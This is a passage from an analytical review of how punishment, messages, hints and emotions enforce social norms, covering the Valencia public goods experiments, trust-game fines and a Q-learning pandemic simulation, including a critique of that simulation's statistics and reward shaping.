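The paper dates the middle column to rounds 16 to 20, but *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, a follow-up by the same team (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016), reports the figures for punishment alone and for punishment with messages as averages over rounds 11 to 20. The follow-up's dating is probably correct, because the earnings reported in the original paper follow exactly from it.

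Students with both tools contributed 36% more than those with punishment alone and 46% more than those with messages alone (the paper reports 52%). The evidence for these gaps is moderate. A test across all three conditions gave p = 0.07 during enforcement, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and p = 0.04 after enforcement ended. A comparison of the combined condition with punishment alone over rounds 11 to 20 gave p = 0.048. Each condition had only twelve groups, so one or two unusually generous groups could noticeably shift an average.

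The punishment groups also started lower. In the first ten rounds, when all conditions were identical, they gave 2 tokens less per round than the groups that would later have both tools. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18) and must be due to chance, but it equals about half of the 3.8-token gap during enforcement. Relative to each condition's starting level, contributions rose by 6.2 tokens with both tools, 4.4 with punishment and 1.6 with messages. Combined enforcement still comes first, though by a smaller margin, and punishment looks much better than messages, a difference the raw averages don't show.

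In rounds 11 to 15, the message groups contributed more than the punishment groups, though the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.08), and they earned clearly more (p = 0.0007). By rounds 16 to 20 both advantages had disappeared. Messages alone at first worked as well as both tools together (p = 0.73) but then fell behind (p = 0.02). Messages therefore worked quickly but wore off as members saw others ignore the amount they had asked for. The possibility of punishment prevented this decline.

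Students who could only punish did so 5.7 times as often as students who could also send messages, and assigned an average of 1.24 points per round, compared with 0.16. Each point destroys 4 tokens, so the punishment-only groups lost about 5 tokens per player per round. With contributions of 10.65 tokens, each player would have earned 26.4 tokens before subtracting these losses, but kept only 21.4. The same groups had earned 23.8 before anyone could punish. Punishment thus raised contributions by 4.4 tokens but lowered earnings by 2.4.

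When students could both punish and send messages, earnings rose from 24.9 tokens to 28.0, 31% more than the groups that could only punish earned in the same rounds. Students with both options seldom had to punish anyone.

Andrighetto and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Noussair and Tucker (2005), in which players could fine each other and also assign disapproval points, which cost the target nothing. Combining the two also raised cooperation more than either alone, but did not prevent the loss of earnings. A disapproval point shows the target that someone is unhappy, whereas the messages in Valencia included an amount and a reason. Students gave the reason "in this way we are all better off" most often, particularly when they could also punish, so the effect does not seem to come mainly from threats.

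### Where the simulation fits and where it fails

Andrighetto and colleagues also simulated the experiment with agents of the salience type, giving the individual and normative drives equal weight. The simulated groups resembled the students in several ways. Cooperation was highest with both tools, while with messages alone it started well and then declined. Agents that could only punish did so far more often than agents with both tools. After enforcement ended, cooperation stayed highest in the groups that had both.

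In the model, a message raises the norm's salience at once, but every unpunished violation lowers it again. Once salience is low enough, the individual drive takes over and the agent defects. Punishment stops this decline, but without messages agents get little information about the norm and mostly follow their payoffs.

In the last ten rounds, cooperation collapses faster among the simulated agents than it did among the students. Andrighetto and colleagues suggest that people notice cooperation slipping and try for a while to sustain it. The agents can't do this, because they only react to what has already happened. A student may keep contributing to set an example, which requires an expectation about how others will respond.

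The model and the data agree only in pattern and ranking, because the agents contribute all or nothing and their contribution levels can't be compared directly with the data. The researchers also did not compare the salience model with one that lacks a normative drive on the same data, and a simpler model might have reproduced the same ranking.

Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), in *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, fitted a simpler model to an experiment in which 625 people played a prisoner's dilemma on a network and cooperation fell from 60% to around 35%. Their agents learn from what they earned and what they could have earned by choosing differently, and also give some weight to a norm of cooperation. The norm becomes more salient when an agent has cooperated and when its neighbours cooperate, and the neighbours' effect is stronger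 if the agent has cooperated too. With four parameters, the model reproduced both the decline in cooperation and the final mix of people, from habitual defectors to habitual cooperators.

Even this fit does not prove that people have internalised a norm. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues discuss work by Horita and colleagues, who found that models of learners with no information about their neighbours' choices explained similar experiments about as well as models in which people deliberately respond to others. In such games a player can work out what the neighbours did from the payoff, so learning from payoffs and following others often lead to the same choice. Experiments that separate the two would have to break the link between payoffs and neighbours' choices. The model also contains no punishment or messages, so it supports the idea of a normative drive but does not test how enforcement contributes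 to it.

### One punisher or three

If punishment itself carries a message, the same fine should work better when it looks more like the judgement of the group. Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2012), in *Distributed Punishment as a Norm-Signalling Tool*, tested this by grouping each human player with three computer-controlled players, without telling them. After ten rounds, zero to three of the computer players punished the human, depending on the condition. Punishment always reduced the human's payoff to zero, no matter how many players took part in it.

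People cooperated most when all three other players punished them, and cooperation collapsed without punishment. Villatoro and colleagues conclude that people attribute a fine from one player to self-interest or spite, but attribute a fine from three players to a shared rule. Nobody states the rule, so the number of punishers serves as a hint.

Another possible explanation is that a player punished by three others may reasonably expect punishment to be more certain next time, so the expected risk may have risen even though the size of the fine was constant. The short paper also gives neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests.

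Simulated agents with the salience mechanism showed the same ordering, but the differences between one, two and three punishers were smaller than among people. These agents count punishments as cues and do not represent a group acting together. With three punishers, agents that learned only from rewards, by Q-learning, cooperated somewhat less than people and salience agents, but still came fairly close to people. Most of the effect in this set-up therefore came from the fine itself. *The norm-signaling effects of group punishment* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2014), a longer journal version, compares punishment by the group with uncoordinated punishment and reaches the same conclusion about equal material incentives.

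### When the target can hit back

In the experiments so far, punished players could not respond directly, as they usually can outside the laboratory. Earlier research found that players retaliate against roughly a quarter of all punishments, and that the prospect of retaliation discourages people from punishing free riders. Some players also use the chance to retaliate to punish those who did not punish a free rider, which amounts to enforcing a metanorm.

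The 2016 follow-up by Andrighetto and colleagues added a stage for counter-punishment and recruited another 192 students at the same laboratory. All groups could punish and counter-punish in rounds 11 to 20. What varied was whether they could talk, and when:

| Communication in rounds 11 to 20 | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| None | 10.03 |
| Normative message when punishing | 15.03 |
| Written message required when counter-punishing | 15.42 |
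| Both kinds | 14.05 |

Any kind of communication raised contributions by at least 4 tokens, and the three conditions with communication did not differ significantly from one another. Communication also raised earnings. Allowing retaliation did little harm compared with the 2013 experiment, in which punishment alone produced 10.65 tokens and combined enforcement 14.46.

Surprisingly, the written messages worked as well as the prepared sentence about what one should contribute, even though they came at the end of the round, only from players who had decided to retaliate, and did not have to state a norm. Players often used them to repeat how much everyone should give, so the two kinds of message differed less in practice than in the design.

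Messages drastically reduced the use of punishment in the 2013 experiment, but in the follow-up, students punished about equally in all four conditions. Being punished in the previous round made students more likely to contribute in the conditions without a normative message, but not in those with one. Where players could ask for a contribution, the requests, rather than punishment, seem to have sustained contributions. On average, players asked for 15 to 16 tokens and got about 15.

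The follow-up cannot show whether messages would have worked as well without the threat of punishment, because every group in it could punish. In the 2013 experiment messages alone did not work as well, but other experiments had the opposite result.

### Talk that lasts longer without punishment

Janssen et al. (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, studied a common-pool resource game that ran in real time. Five players moved around a grid and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. Tokens grew back faster where enough others remained nearby. A group that grabbed everything at once would get little more than the 210 tokens on the grid at the start, while a patient group could collect about 665 in a four-minute period. In some periods, players could pay one token to take two from someone else. In others, they could chat in writing beforehand, and in some they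 could do both.

The experiment involved 165 people in 33 groups. Each group played three periods with punishment, messages or both, and three periods with neither. Some groups had these options first and others had them last. Groups that started without them stripped the grid of tokens within about 90 seconds. Communication changed this, as groups used the chat to agree on when and where to harvest, for example by leaving the tokens alone for a set time.

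In a statistical analysis of all periods, being able to communicate added about 92 tokens to a baseline of 298. Being able to punish added 4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and combining the two brought no significant extra gain. The clearest contrast appeared after the options ended:

- Groups that had only communicated kept their earnings at nearly the same level.
- Groups that had communicated and punished earned significantly less than before.

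This contradicts the Valencia result, in which cooperation after enforcement ended was highest in groups that had had both punishment and messages, and messages alone no longer had an effect.

Janssen et al. found that the decline occurred only in groups that had used punishment. Groups that could have punished but never did kept cooperating. Janssen et al. conclude that using punishment undermines the agreement people have made. But the agreement may already have been weak in the groups that punished, and punishment may have been a symptom of this. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because groups decided for themselves whether to punish.

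Several differences between the experiments may explain the contradiction. Players in Valencia could send only one sentence with a number and one of three reasons, while the groups on the grid could talk, make a plan and settle doubts about it. Such an agreement may need no enforcement, whereas a one-line demand that nobody can enforce stops working once somebody ignores it. The task on the grid was also harder. A player who lost two tokens without explanation could not tell whether the offence was speed, greed or harvesting in the wrong place. Punished players did not change their behaviour when there had been no prior communication, while those who could communicate slowed down.

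Two other studies had similar results. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, used a public goods game in which benefits do not rise in proportion to contributions. Punishment did not increase cooperation, with or without communication, and communication was significantly more effective. The working paper *Covenants before the swords* examined the order in which groups of unequal members received the two tools. Communication greatly reduced the use of punishment when groups received it first. If punishment came first, groups built up a history of punishing one another and were less likely to reach an agreement later.

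### Punishment across 360 versions of the game

Each of these experiments varies one or two features and fixes dozens of others, such as group size, number of rounds and the price of a punishment. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 such features at once. They ran public goods games under 360 conditions with 7,100 participants recruited online. The conditions came in pairs that differed only in whether punishment was allowed.

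On average, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. It lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody contributes everything. A second wave, with 40 new conditions and 8 to 12 groups in each, again found higher contributions with punishment, but a smaller drop in earnings, from 0.72 to 0.68.

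The effect of punishment varied widely by condition, from raising earnings by 43% to cutting them by 44%. Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to predict how well groups with punishment would do in the second. It explained 53% of the variation. They gave the same task to 53 academics and 500 laypeople, none of whom predicted better than the model.

Whether players could chat was by far the most useful feature for the model's predictions. When the researchers scrambled it, prediction error rose by 60%, compared with 18% for the next feature, whether tokens started in the common pot or in players' own accounts. Chat consistently made punishment more beneficial. Longer games did so only if players could chat, which is consistent with groups first settling on a rule and then rarely having to enforce it. How much damage a punishment did relative to its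 cost hardly mattered, although experimenters have given it much attention.

Like the Valencia experiments, these results indicate that punishment without communication tends to waste resources. They also make it less surprising that studies with different designs reach different conclusions about whether to add punishment to communication. They provide little evidence about which kind of talk matters, since participants can use a chat window for plans, promises, threats, jokes and reproaches. Alsobay and colleagues suggest splitting communication into finer categories in later work.

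### Small fines and information about the norm

Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao (2021), in *Deviant or Wrong?*, limited communication to a single statement and varied its content. Their 418 participants played a trust game in which an investor with 8 points sent 0, 4 or 8 of them to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the trustee decided how much to return. The investor could ask for at least half of the tripled sum, which was 6 points if they had sent 4 (low stakes) and 12 if they had sent 8 (high stakes).

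In some conditions, a trustee who ignored the request lost 5 points. This fine does not deter anyone who cares only about money, because returning the requested amount costs more than the fine. Some trustees also read that most participants in an earlier survey thought one *should* return at least half (normative information), or that most trustees in an earlier experiment *had* returned at least half (empirical information).

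The researchers describe the trustee's choice with a number *k*, the weight that person gives to the norm. Falling short of the norm by one point feels like losing *k* points. The thresholds for complying follow by simple arithmetic:

- Without a fine, a trustee who returns nothing saves 6 points at low stakes and feels a loss of 6*k*. Complying is better only if *k* is greater than 1.
- With the fine, the saving shrinks to 1 point, so a *k* above 1/6 is enough.
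- At high stakes, the fine reduces the saving from 12 points to 7, and *k* must exceed 7/12.

A fine that is too weak to work alone can therefore get people who care moderately about a norm to follow it, provided they believe it requires half. The model predicts that a fine and information together work better than either one alone, and that this advantage is clearer at low stakes.

The trustees returned the following shares of what they had received:

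| Condition | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No fine, no information | 28.7% | 36.5% |
| Fine | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| Normative information | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| Empirical information | 23.3% | 30.9% |
| Fine and normative information | 42.7% | 31.6% |
| Fine and empirical information | 32.1% | 22.2% |

Neither a fine nor information had a significant effect alone. At low stakes, combining the fine with normative information raised the share of choices in which trustees met the request in full from 40% to 77%. At high stakes, this combination did not help, and combining the fine with empirical information backfired. Trustees then kept everything in 52% of cases, twice as often as without a fine or information.

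To find out why, Bicchieri and colleagues asked 178 other students what they considered right. At low stakes, most thought it was enough to return the original investment or a little more, so the normative statement set a higher standard than they already had. At high stakes, 53% already believed that trustees should return at least half, so the statement was not new to them. But only 21% expected that trustees most often returned half.

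This doubt probably explains the backfire. The statement about earlier trustees did not specify the stakes, so those who had a lot to lose could tell themselves that people had returned half only when little money was at stake. A further survey supported this reading. A fine seems unjustified to people who don't believe the claim behind it, and some respond by giving nothing.

In the salience model, an explicit statement of the norm always adds 0.99, regardless of who makes it or how credible it is. An agent built that way could not reproduce the high-stakes result. To do so, it would need a way to judge whether a message applies to its own situation.

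## Sanctions, messages and hints compared in a simulated pandemic

Unlike the experiments discussed so far, Tzeng and colleagues' simulated pandemic directly compares punishment, messages, emotional signals and hints. They concluded that the society with hints learned the norm fastest, stayed healthiest and met more of its goals than any other. Their agents learn only from rewards and have no norm salience or normative drive.

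### A town with four places

*Understanding the Interplay of Social Signals and Values in Norm Emergence*, Tzeng's 2023 dissertation, contains the same experiment and describes the simulated world in detail. The world has 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. Each agent has its own home, and all share a park, a cafe and a vaccination clinic. An agent's goal is to rest, hike, shop or get vaccinated, and at every step it chooses one of the four places. Any two agents in the same place may meet.

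A healthy agent that meets an infected one has an 80% chance of catching the disease, or 40% if it is vaccinated. An infected agent has no symptoms at first, but may then develop mild symptoms, become critically ill and die. Vaccination halves the chance of moving to a worse stage, and staying at home doubles the chance of recovering.

From the start, a norm prohibits agents with mild or critical symptoms from being in the park, the cafe or the clinic. Agents judge one another's health by appearance, so they make mistakes. A healthy agent looks ill 20% of the time, perhaps because of watery eyes, and a mildly ill one looks healthy 30% of the time.

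An agent that sees someone ill in public may force them into quarantine, which keeps them at home for the next few steps. The chance is 50% if the symptoms look mild and 80% if they look critical. Observers can misjudge symptoms, so they would quarantine a mildly ill agent 0.6 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 38% of the time. They would also quarantine a healthy agent 13% of the time, so even healthy agents risk a penalty whenever they go out.

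Quarantine is a material sanction, but unlike the laboratory fines, it removes an infected agent from public places and speeds up its recovery. It would therefore slow the epidemic even if no agent learned from it.

### What the agents learn from

The agents use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier. These are the rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent reaches its goal | +1 |
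| The agent misses its goal | −1 |
| The agent goes into forced quarantine | −1 |
| The agent dies | −2 |
| The agent is pleased with itself for keeping the norm, or feels guilty for breaking it | +0.5 or −0.5 |
| Another agent approves or disapproves | +0.5 or −0.5 |

Agents in the simulation give up nothing when they react to a violation, so the second-order free-rider problem cannot arise. The simulation therefore cannot show whether hints would survive because they are less of a burden to give than punishments.

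The agents also pool what they learn, which Tzeng and colleagues justify by assuming that bystanders learn from what happens to others. Pooling makes learning faster, but it also means that two agents in the same situation have the same estimate of each action's value. They will tend to act alike, whatever reactions they receive, which makes the 90% threshold for norm emergence easier to reach. A society of 100 separate learners might take much longer to reach it or might never reach it.

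Each simulated world lasts 2,000 steps and settles within the first 1,500. The researchers trained the agents for 100,000 steps and averaged the results over 20 runs.

### Five societies

The societies differ only in how agents react to one another's behaviour:

| Society | Forced quarantine | Other reaction | No reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 100% |
| Penalty | 38% | – | 62% |
| Tell | 20% | Message, 18% | 62% |
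| Emote | 20% | Expressed emotion, 18% | 62% |
| Hint | 20% | Hint, 18% | 62% |

In the tell society, a healthy agent tells an infected one that being out in public leads to punishment. Tzeng and colleagues modelled this message on the 2013 experiment in Valencia, but used only the threat of punishment, one of the three reasons students could give there. In the emote society, adapted from the emotion model in *Noe*, a violator meets with disapproval and may feel guilty. Disapproval and guilt both lower its reward immediately.

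In the hint society, disapproval has the same immediate effect, and the agent also infers from it that a penalty may follow later. Tzeng and colleagues represent this expectation, and the one that a message creates, through reward shaping. The dissertation gives this formula for the extra reward:

extra reward = κ × γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Φ, the *potential*, is the reward or punishment an agent has reason to expect in a situation. γ is the discount factor, set at 0.9. κ is the certainty of the expected sanction, which is 0.5 for a message and 0.3 for a hint. The value for a hint is lower because the receiver has to guess its meaning. The researchers chose these values empirically and report that the trends held when they changed the parameters.

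### What happened in each society

| Measure | None | Penalty | Emote | Tell | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of infected agents staying at home | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Agents in forced quarantine | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Healthy | 46% | 78% | 67% | 76% | 98% |
| Infected | 13% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Dead | 41% | 20% | 29% | 21% | 2% |
| Vaccinated | 82% | 37% | 33% | 35% | 94% |
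| Average goal satisfaction | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The hint society did best on every measure. Any form of enforcement was also far better than none. When nobody reacted, 39% of infected agents went out, compared with at most 5% in the four enforcing societies, which therefore all passed the 90% threshold for the stay-home norm.

The penalty and tell societies had almost the same results, even though the tell society replaced nearly half of the quarantines with messages that cost nothing. Adding messages to the option to punish raised cooperation in the Valencia laboratory, but in this simulation messages replaced some of the punishments.

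The claim about speed has the weakest support. Tzeng and colleagues write that the hint society crossed the 90% threshold first, followed by the emote society, but they do not report how many steps either took. They plot the first 500 steps separately because the differences are noticeable there. Their three hypotheses concern disease control, isolation and goals, all measured after the societies had settled, so none of the statistical tests addresses the "faster emergence" in the paper's title.

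It is also unclear whether the plots show agents during or after training. The 100,000 training steps equal fifty worlds of 2,000 steps. If the plotted agents had already finished training, the curves show how quickly trained agents bring an epidemic under control, whereas the question that matters for norm emergence is how quickly agents learn the norm.

The statistics for isolation have another problem. Tzeng and colleagues report p < 0.001 for every comparison, but isolation in the hint and penalty societies differs by only 0.29 standard deviations. If each society contributed 20 independent runs, the test statistic could be at most about 0.29 × √20 = 1.3, and a p-value below 0.001 requires well over 3. The tests must have used many more observations, perhaps individual time steps. Successive steps of one run are not independent, so such tests greatly overstate how certain a small gap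 is. The gaps in health exceed three standard deviations and are less likely to be due to chance.

### Equal numbers of reactions, unequal rewards

Agents that receive more information can learn better, so Tzeng and colleagues made the societies comparable by setting the total share of reactions at 38% in all four enforcing societies. This equalises how often agents receive a reaction, but not how much each reaction changes their rewards.

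The difference is easiest to see when the societies are arranged by what the second reaction adds:

| | No expected later penalty | Expected later penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **No immediate emotional effect** | Penalty: 78% healthy | Tell: 76% healthy |
| **Immediate emotional effect** | Emote: 67% healthy | Hint: 98% healthy |

Adding either effect alone did not improve on plain penalties, but adding both did. The comparison is imperfect because the penalty society used quarantine more often and the expected penalty has a different weight for messages and hints. Still, it suggests that the hint society did well because its agents received two kinds of reward at once.

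That advantage has little to do with hinting as such. An angry message telling Ben that he will end up in quarantine also expresses an emotion and warns of a penalty. In this simulation, such a message would differ from a hint only in having a κ of 0.5 instead of 0.3. The researchers did not include a society that used angry messages, so they could not separate the effect of an implicit signal from the effect of combining an emotion with a warning.

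Adding up the weights shows how far the societies differ in the average penalty for a violation. Quarantine counts as 1. On the most direct reading of the published weights, disapproval counts as 0.5, the threat in a message as 0.5 and the threat in a hint as 0.3:

- **Penalty:** 0.38 × 1 = 0.38
- **Tell:** 0.20 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.29
- **Emote:** 0.20 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.29
- **Hint:** 0.20 × 1 + 0.18 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.34

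These sums leave out any guilt that an agent feels when nobody reacts. On this reading, hint agents lost about a fifth more per violation than tell or emote agents. They lost less than agents in the penalty society, so the size of the loss cannot explain why the hint society did better than the penalty society.

An earlier run of the experiment, which Tzeng presented in the 2023 defence slides, supports a different reading. In that run, the researchers adjusted the mix of reactions to give every society the same expected payoff. They used 36% messages, 12% expressed emotions or 10% hints, each with 20% quarantine. These mixes all come to exactly 0.38, the same as the penalty society, if an expressed emotion counts as 1.5 and a hint as 1.8. The 1.5 could be 1 for another agent's disapproval plus 0.5 for the violator's own guilt, and the 1.8 could include a further 0.3 for the expected penalty.

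With these weights, the published mix gives an average penalty of 0.38 for the penalty society, 0.29 for tell, 0.47 for emote and 0.52 for hint. Hint agents would then have faced the highest penalty, about 80% above that of tell agents. But the emote society would have had the second-highest penalty, and it had the worst health of the four enforcing societies. The average penalty alone therefore doesn't explain the ranking on either reading. Both readings give the hint society a higher average penalty than the tell society, so the comparison between those two was unequal.

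### Health, isolation and vaccination

In the hint society, 98% of agents were healthy, compared with 78% in the penalty society. Infected agents stayed home at almost the same rate in both (99% and 96%), but vaccination rates were 94% and 37%. Vaccination therefore seems the obvious explanation for the gap in health, although the stay-home norm did not require it.

The vaccine protects agents equally well in every society, so its benefit to the agents themselves, which Tzeng and colleagues give as the reason, does not explain the difference in vaccination. Only about a third of the agents in the other enforcing societies learned to get vaccinated. The description of the model contains no other explanation for the difference.

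The low rates may be a side effect of the norm. It bars agents with symptoms from certain places, including the clinic, and a healthy agent going there to be vaccinated looks ill 20% of the time. Enforcement could therefore discourage visits to the clinic, which would fit the 82% vaccination rate when nobody enforced anything. Agents may also have less reason to get vaccinated when the sick stay at home. Both explanations also apply to the hint society, so its 94% vaccination rate remains unexplained.

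The earlier run casts doubt on the idea that vaccination explains the gap in health. The societies without reactions and with penalties had nearly the same results in both runs, but the other three changed:

| Society | Run | Infected agents who went out | Vaccinated | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | Earlier, 36% messages | 6.6% | 37% | 65% |
| Tell | Published, 18% messages | 5% | 35% | 76% |
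| Emote | Earlier, 12% emotions | 0.7% | 11% | 97% |
| Emote | Published, 18% emotions | 5% | 33% | 67% |
| Hint | Earlier, 10% hints | 0.2% | 99% | 99% |
| Hint | Published, 18% hints | 1% | 94% | 98% |

Health follows isolation of the infected more closely than it follows vaccination. In the earlier run, 97% of the agents in the emote society were healthy although only 11% had been vaccinated. In the published run, 82% of the agents in the society without reactions were vaccinated, but fewer than half were healthy. In every society with more than 95% healthy agents, at most 1% of the infected went out, compared with at least 3.5% in the other societies. Raising isolation from 0.95 to 0.99 leaves only a fifth as many infected agents in public, which can matter a great deal when each meeting infects with a probability of up to 80%.

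The low infection rate could also be the cause of high isolation scores. In the published hint society, an average of 0.22 agents out of 100 were infected, so at most steps nobody was. Isolation is measured as the percentage of infected agents who stay at home, with no rule given for steps when nobody is infected. If the program counts those steps as full compliance, any society that gets rid of the disease, by whatever means, would score close to 1 on isolation, and the results would show little about how willing agents were to follow the norm.

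The hint society was the healthiest in both runs, but the emote society fell from second in health in the earlier run to fourth in the published one. The emote society also had the highest goal satisfaction in the earlier run, at 0.32 against 0.31 for the hint society. If the mix of reactions was the only change, raising the share of expressed emotions from 12% to 18% made the emote society much less healthy, which is hard to explain. Other parts of the program may have changed too. Hints outperformed penalties in both runs, but expressed emotions did so in only one.

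### Where the text and the table disagree

The published paper is inconsistent about the emote society. According to a figure caption, this society had fewer infected and dead agents than the other baselines despite its lower vaccination rate, but in the results table it had more of both than the penalty and tell societies. The discussion also ranks emote agents above penalty and tell agents in willingness to isolate, while the table gives 0.95 for emote, 0.95 for tell and 0.96 for penalty.

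These sentences closely match the earlier run, in which the emote society had low vaccination and few infections and deaths. The text was probably written for those results and not fully revised. If so, the statement that emote agents passed the 90% threshold faster than penalty and tell agents may also come from the earlier run, and it cannot be checked against the published numbers.

Other slips have less effect on the conclusions. The paper calls the difference in goal satisfaction between the hint and emote societies small, but the table gives it as 3.67 standard deviations, the largest gap on that measure. The paper refers to a mask-wearing norm, although the agents in this experiment have no masks. It also introduces a formal statement of the vaccination norm but then gives a sentence about self-isolation. The dissertation says in one caption that vaccinated agents are more likely to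 become critically ill than unvaccinated ones, the reverse of how it defines the vaccine's effect. The numbers in the results table are therefore a safer guide than the surrounding text.

### Why the weight on a message matters

Reward shaping can change which behaviour an agent learns as well as how fast it learns. For example, if a trainer rewards a robot for every step towards a door, the robot may learn to walk back and forth and never go through. Walking back and forth is the best behaviour only while the extra rewards last.

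Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the condition under which this cannot happen. The extra reward must be the difference between two potentials:

extra reward = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

An agent receives a situation's potential when it enters and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole sequence of actions, the potentials in between cancel out, leaving only the potential of the starting situation, which the agent's choices can't affect. The best course of action without shaping is therefore still the best with it. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward can make an inferior course of action look best, unless something more is known about the environment.

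In the formula for messages and hints, κ multiplies only the first of the two potentials, so they no longer cancel out. Suppose that Ben is ill, that being out while ill has a potential of −1 because of the expected quarantine, and that being at home has a potential of 0. Ben goes to the cafe for one step and then returns home. With γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards are as follows:

| Shaping | Going out | Coming home (discounted) | Total |
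|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no weight | −0.90 | +0.90 | 0 |
| Message, κ = 0.5 | −0.45 | +0.90 | +0.45 |
| Hint, κ = 0.3 | −0.27 | +0.90 | +0.63 |

Taken literally, the formula gives Ben a bonus for breaking the norm. The bonus is larger for a hint than for a message, because a less certain warning reduces what Ben loses when he leaves but not what he regains when he returns. The bonus grows with every step of a longer stay.

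Hint agents in the simulation did the opposite and stayed at home more than any others, so the program probably applies the shaping in some other way. It may count only the warning and never add anything back, in which case a hint or a message works as an additional fine. The sums of expected penalties above assume this. An additional fine also breaks the guarantee, because it makes going out less attractive than the risk of quarantine alone would.

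Putting the weight in front of the whole difference would solve the problem:

extra reward = κ × (γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation))

This is the same as using a smaller potential, so the shaping rewards cancel out again. A hint would then be a weaker message. Either could help an agent find the best course of action sooner, but neither could change which course is best. However, this guarantee was proved for a single learner in an environment that doesn't change. When 100 agents learn at once, shaping can still affect which of several stable patterns they settle into.

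The emotional rewards in the simulation also lack the guarantee. An agent's guilt is an *intrinsic* reward, meaning one that comes from inside the agent. Adding such rewards can change which behaviour is best, and *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives a method for converting them into a form that doesn't. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the method subtracts all the intrinsic rewards that the agent has collected at the last step of an episode.

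Whether a simulation of norms should keep the guarantee depends on what a message is supposed to do. If it only informs an agent about penalties, it should leave the best course of action unchanged, because the penalties are the same whether or not anyone mentions them. If it also gives the agent a reason to comply for the norm's own sake, as in the salience model, it should change what the agent wants. Guilt is meant to do this, so converting it to keep the guarantee would defeat its purpose. Tzeng and colleagues describe messages and hints as knowledge about future punishment, which should not change the best course of action, but the weight they use can change it. The higher compliance of hint agents may therefore come from better information or from a change in which action earns the most reward.

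### Signals that nobody can misread or fake

Tzeng and colleagues assume that agents can interpret one another's communication and that all of it is honest. This removes the main disadvantage of hints, which is that the receiver can misread them, so simulated agents never connect a cold look with the wrong action. Their only uncertainty is the κ of 0.3, which is the same for every hint, regardless of who gives it or how often earlier hints have proved right.

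Honest signals also keep messages credible. In the tell society, warnings about quarantine are always sincere, and quarantine does follow some violations. In the trust game of Bicchieri and colleagues, people who doubted a claim about the norm sometimes gave nothing in response. An agent with a fixed κ could not react that way or learn to ignore neighbours who threaten quarantine but never report anyone, so empty threats would work as well as real ones.

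The assumption matters more for hints than for quarantine, which affects an agent the same way whether or not it understands the reason. To test whether soft signals can replace hard ones, a simulation would need agents that sometimes misread hints or send false ones, and that adjust how much weight they give each source. Explicit messages might do better than hints there, because the receiver would know which rule it had broken.

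## Emotional signals as enforcement

In the pandemic simulation, another agent's disapproval and a violator's own guilt each counted for half a point, but they work differently. Ana's look of disgust is a mild external penalty that affects Ben only if he notices it. Guilt is a penalty he carries with him, and pride in a clean sink is a reward.

The economist Jon Elster includes both routes in his definition of a social norm. Staller and Petta (2001), in *Introducing Emotions into the Computational Study of Social Norms*, explain that Elster also thinks emotions make outside sanctions effective. People who sanction someone act out of contempt or disgust, and the target feels shame when they recognise that contempt, even if the sanction costs nothing. Elster's view would help explain why free disapproval points made fines more effective in Noussair and Tucker's experiment. It also implies that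 a fine loses some of its force if Ben thinks Ana just wants his five euros.

### How a model represents an emotion

In *Noe*, which Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh built before the pandemic simulation, an emotion has a target, an intensity and a rate of decay. A rule compares an agent's action with the one the norm prescribes, and produces a positive emotion if they match and a negative one if they differ. Each agent applies this rule to its own behaviour, which produces something like pride or guilt, and to the behaviour it sees in others, which produces approval or anger.

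An emotion lasts two steps and weakens by one unit per step, but emotions from several onlookers add up. When a norm applies to an agent's choice of action, the agent multiplies the expected result of each option by a factor that depends on the emotions around it. The idea is that people surrounded by anger overestimate how badly a violation will turn out.

This coding reduces anger, disdain and disgust to the same negative number, and does the same to guilt and shame. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) cites psychological work in which guilt moves people to repair the damage while shame moves them to hide. A model with a single number for both emotions cannot produce an agent that hides its violations and so looks well behaved to its neighbours.

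In Staller and Petta's simulation, expected guilt is the only thing that enforces the norm, because nobody reacts to a violation. Fifty agents search for food on a small grid for 2,000 rounds and can attack a neighbour who is eating. The norm is that food belongs to whoever finds it. An agent's urge to attack is 8,000 minus its current strength, so weak agents have the strongest urge. If the neighbour owns the food, the agent subtracts a fixed weight, which represents the guilt it expects, and gives up the attack if the result is negative. For example, an agent with a strength of 2,500 has an urge of 5,500, so it won't attack an owner if the weight is 6,000 but may if the weight is 5,000.

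| Weight of the norm | Attacks | Average strength | Spread of strength (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,308 | 4,020 | 1,722 |
| 4,000 | 8,431 | 4,290 | 1,571 |
| 6,000 | 5,070 | 5,018 | 1,467 |
| 7,000 | 3,289 | 5,408 | 1,413 |
| 8,000 | 1,482 | 5,955 | 418 |

Weak guilt achieved little because it restrained only agents that had already eaten well. At a weight of 6,000, an agent respects the norm only once its strength reaches 2,000, which took the average agent about half the simulation. By then some agents were far stronger than others, so inequality fell sharply only when the norm outweighed any hunger. Some attacks continued even then, because the norm does not protect an agent eating food that belongs to someone else.

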